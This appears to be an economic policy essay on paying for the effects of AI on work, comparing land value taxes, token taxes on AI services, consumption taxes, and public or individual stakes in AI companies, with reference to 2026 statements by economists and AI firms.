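A land value tax charges owners for the site but not the building, so it doesn't discourage construction, and owners can't move land to a tax haven. Its main limit is the revenue it can raise. Natural resources, including land, earn at most about 5% of income. If that share held in the United States, taxing all of it could pay each adult about $5,700 a year, or more if AI raised rents.

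Homeowners are the strongest opponents of a new land tax because it lowers the price of their land at once. A plot that earns $10,000 a year and sells for $333,000 would lose half its value if the government took half the rent. A retired couple could own an expensive plot but have little cash to pay the tax. Pittsburgh taxed land more heavily than buildings for most of the twentieth century, but stopped in 2001 after a revaluation sharply raised many owners' bills. Anyone who buys land at the lower price would also gain a windfall from repeal, so some owners will always have a reason to campaign for it.

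Language models read and write text in small chunks called tokens, and AI companies charge for each one. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage tax on tokens at the point of sale. The country where the customer lives would collect it, so poorer countries would get a share of the revenue even if every data center were abroad.

Enforcing a token tax remains an unsolved problem. A company can underreport its tokens, and different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check reported tokens against their own logs. If that failed, tax officials would charge a standard rate for each type of model or, as a last resort, inspect the model itself. At present, only the inspection would work. Firms that run free models on their own computers would escape the tax unless governments tracked the chips. The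 United States has threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, so Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together.

A token tax would also miss most of the work that AI takes over, because it would cover only AI services sold to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. If an accounting firm replaced a $30-an-hour bookkeeper with AI that does an hour's work for $2, it would pay no tax. If the tax did cover businesses, it would need a rate of 300% to replace the $6 an hour that a 20% tax on the bookkeeper's wage had raised. The same percentage would raise less as AI got cheaper, which is why token taxes rank last. A general consumption tax would at least apply to the accounting firm's bill when a household pays it.

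### What governments and companies proposed in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) introduces a statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released on July 13, 2026. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organized the statement. It warns that AI may become "radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. Axios reported in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) that the statement was approaching 2,000 signatures, from people as politically far apart as Paul Krugman and Niall Ferguson.

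The breadth came partly from leaving out specific policies. The text has four sentences, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), and it asks leaders to build incentives, guardrails and institutions without saying which. Economists still disagree about how AI will affect the number of jobs. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

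AI companies have been more specific. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes responses to three levels of unemployment. At about 5%, it would open the new capital accounts to more people and let the accounts, now limited to index funds, hold stakes in AI companies. At 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance. Beyond that, it lists basic income, sovereign wealth funds and shared equity, though Anthropic is less certain about these. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested taxing AI companies or raising the capital gains tax to fund a basic income, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). OpenAI also supports higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder.

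These companies would pay some of the taxes they propose, which counts in their favor. They would also gain from a public that owned their shares and therefore wanted their profits to stay high. None of these proposals binds the companies unless Congress acts.

### Acting before the evidence is in

The case for waiting is that taxing compute too early could hurt workers. The tax makes chips and data centers more expensive to build, so if AI helps most workers, the tax will have slowed the growth of their pay for no benefit. Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing compute and robots while people are still the main consumers, except as a second choice if consumption taxes fall short. For now they favor better consumption taxes, ways to identify rents, and public or individual stakes in AI companies. Korinek, who is on leave from his university to work at Anthropic, argues in the Stanford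 release that earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

If AI disappoints, giving people assets would do less harm than taxing machines. If a government put 1% of American output, about $1,150 per adult, into individual accounts each year for ten years, each adult would own about $13,800 at a 4% return. If AI then disappointed, people would still own that money and would have saved more than they otherwise would. But if wages collapsed in the eleventh year, the accounts would pay only about $550 a year. Starting small helps mainly if the payments can grow quickly when needed.

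Lawmakers could write that growth into the law by making contributions rise as labor's share of income falls. That share is a better trigger than the unemployment rate, which did not count the people who left the American labor force in November 2026. Anthropic also advises governments to watch labor's share of income, along with wages. A later parliament could repeal the trigger before it took effect, and would meet less resistance if nobody had yet received anything.

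Starting payments early would give people something to defend while governments still need their work and taxes. In Alaska, nearly 600,000 people receive the dividend and the adults can vote, yet it has shrunk to about a quarter of the amount set by its formula. The British accounts were much smaller and had no comparable group of voters behind them, but each belonged to a named child, and the government that ended the program did not take back the existing accounts.
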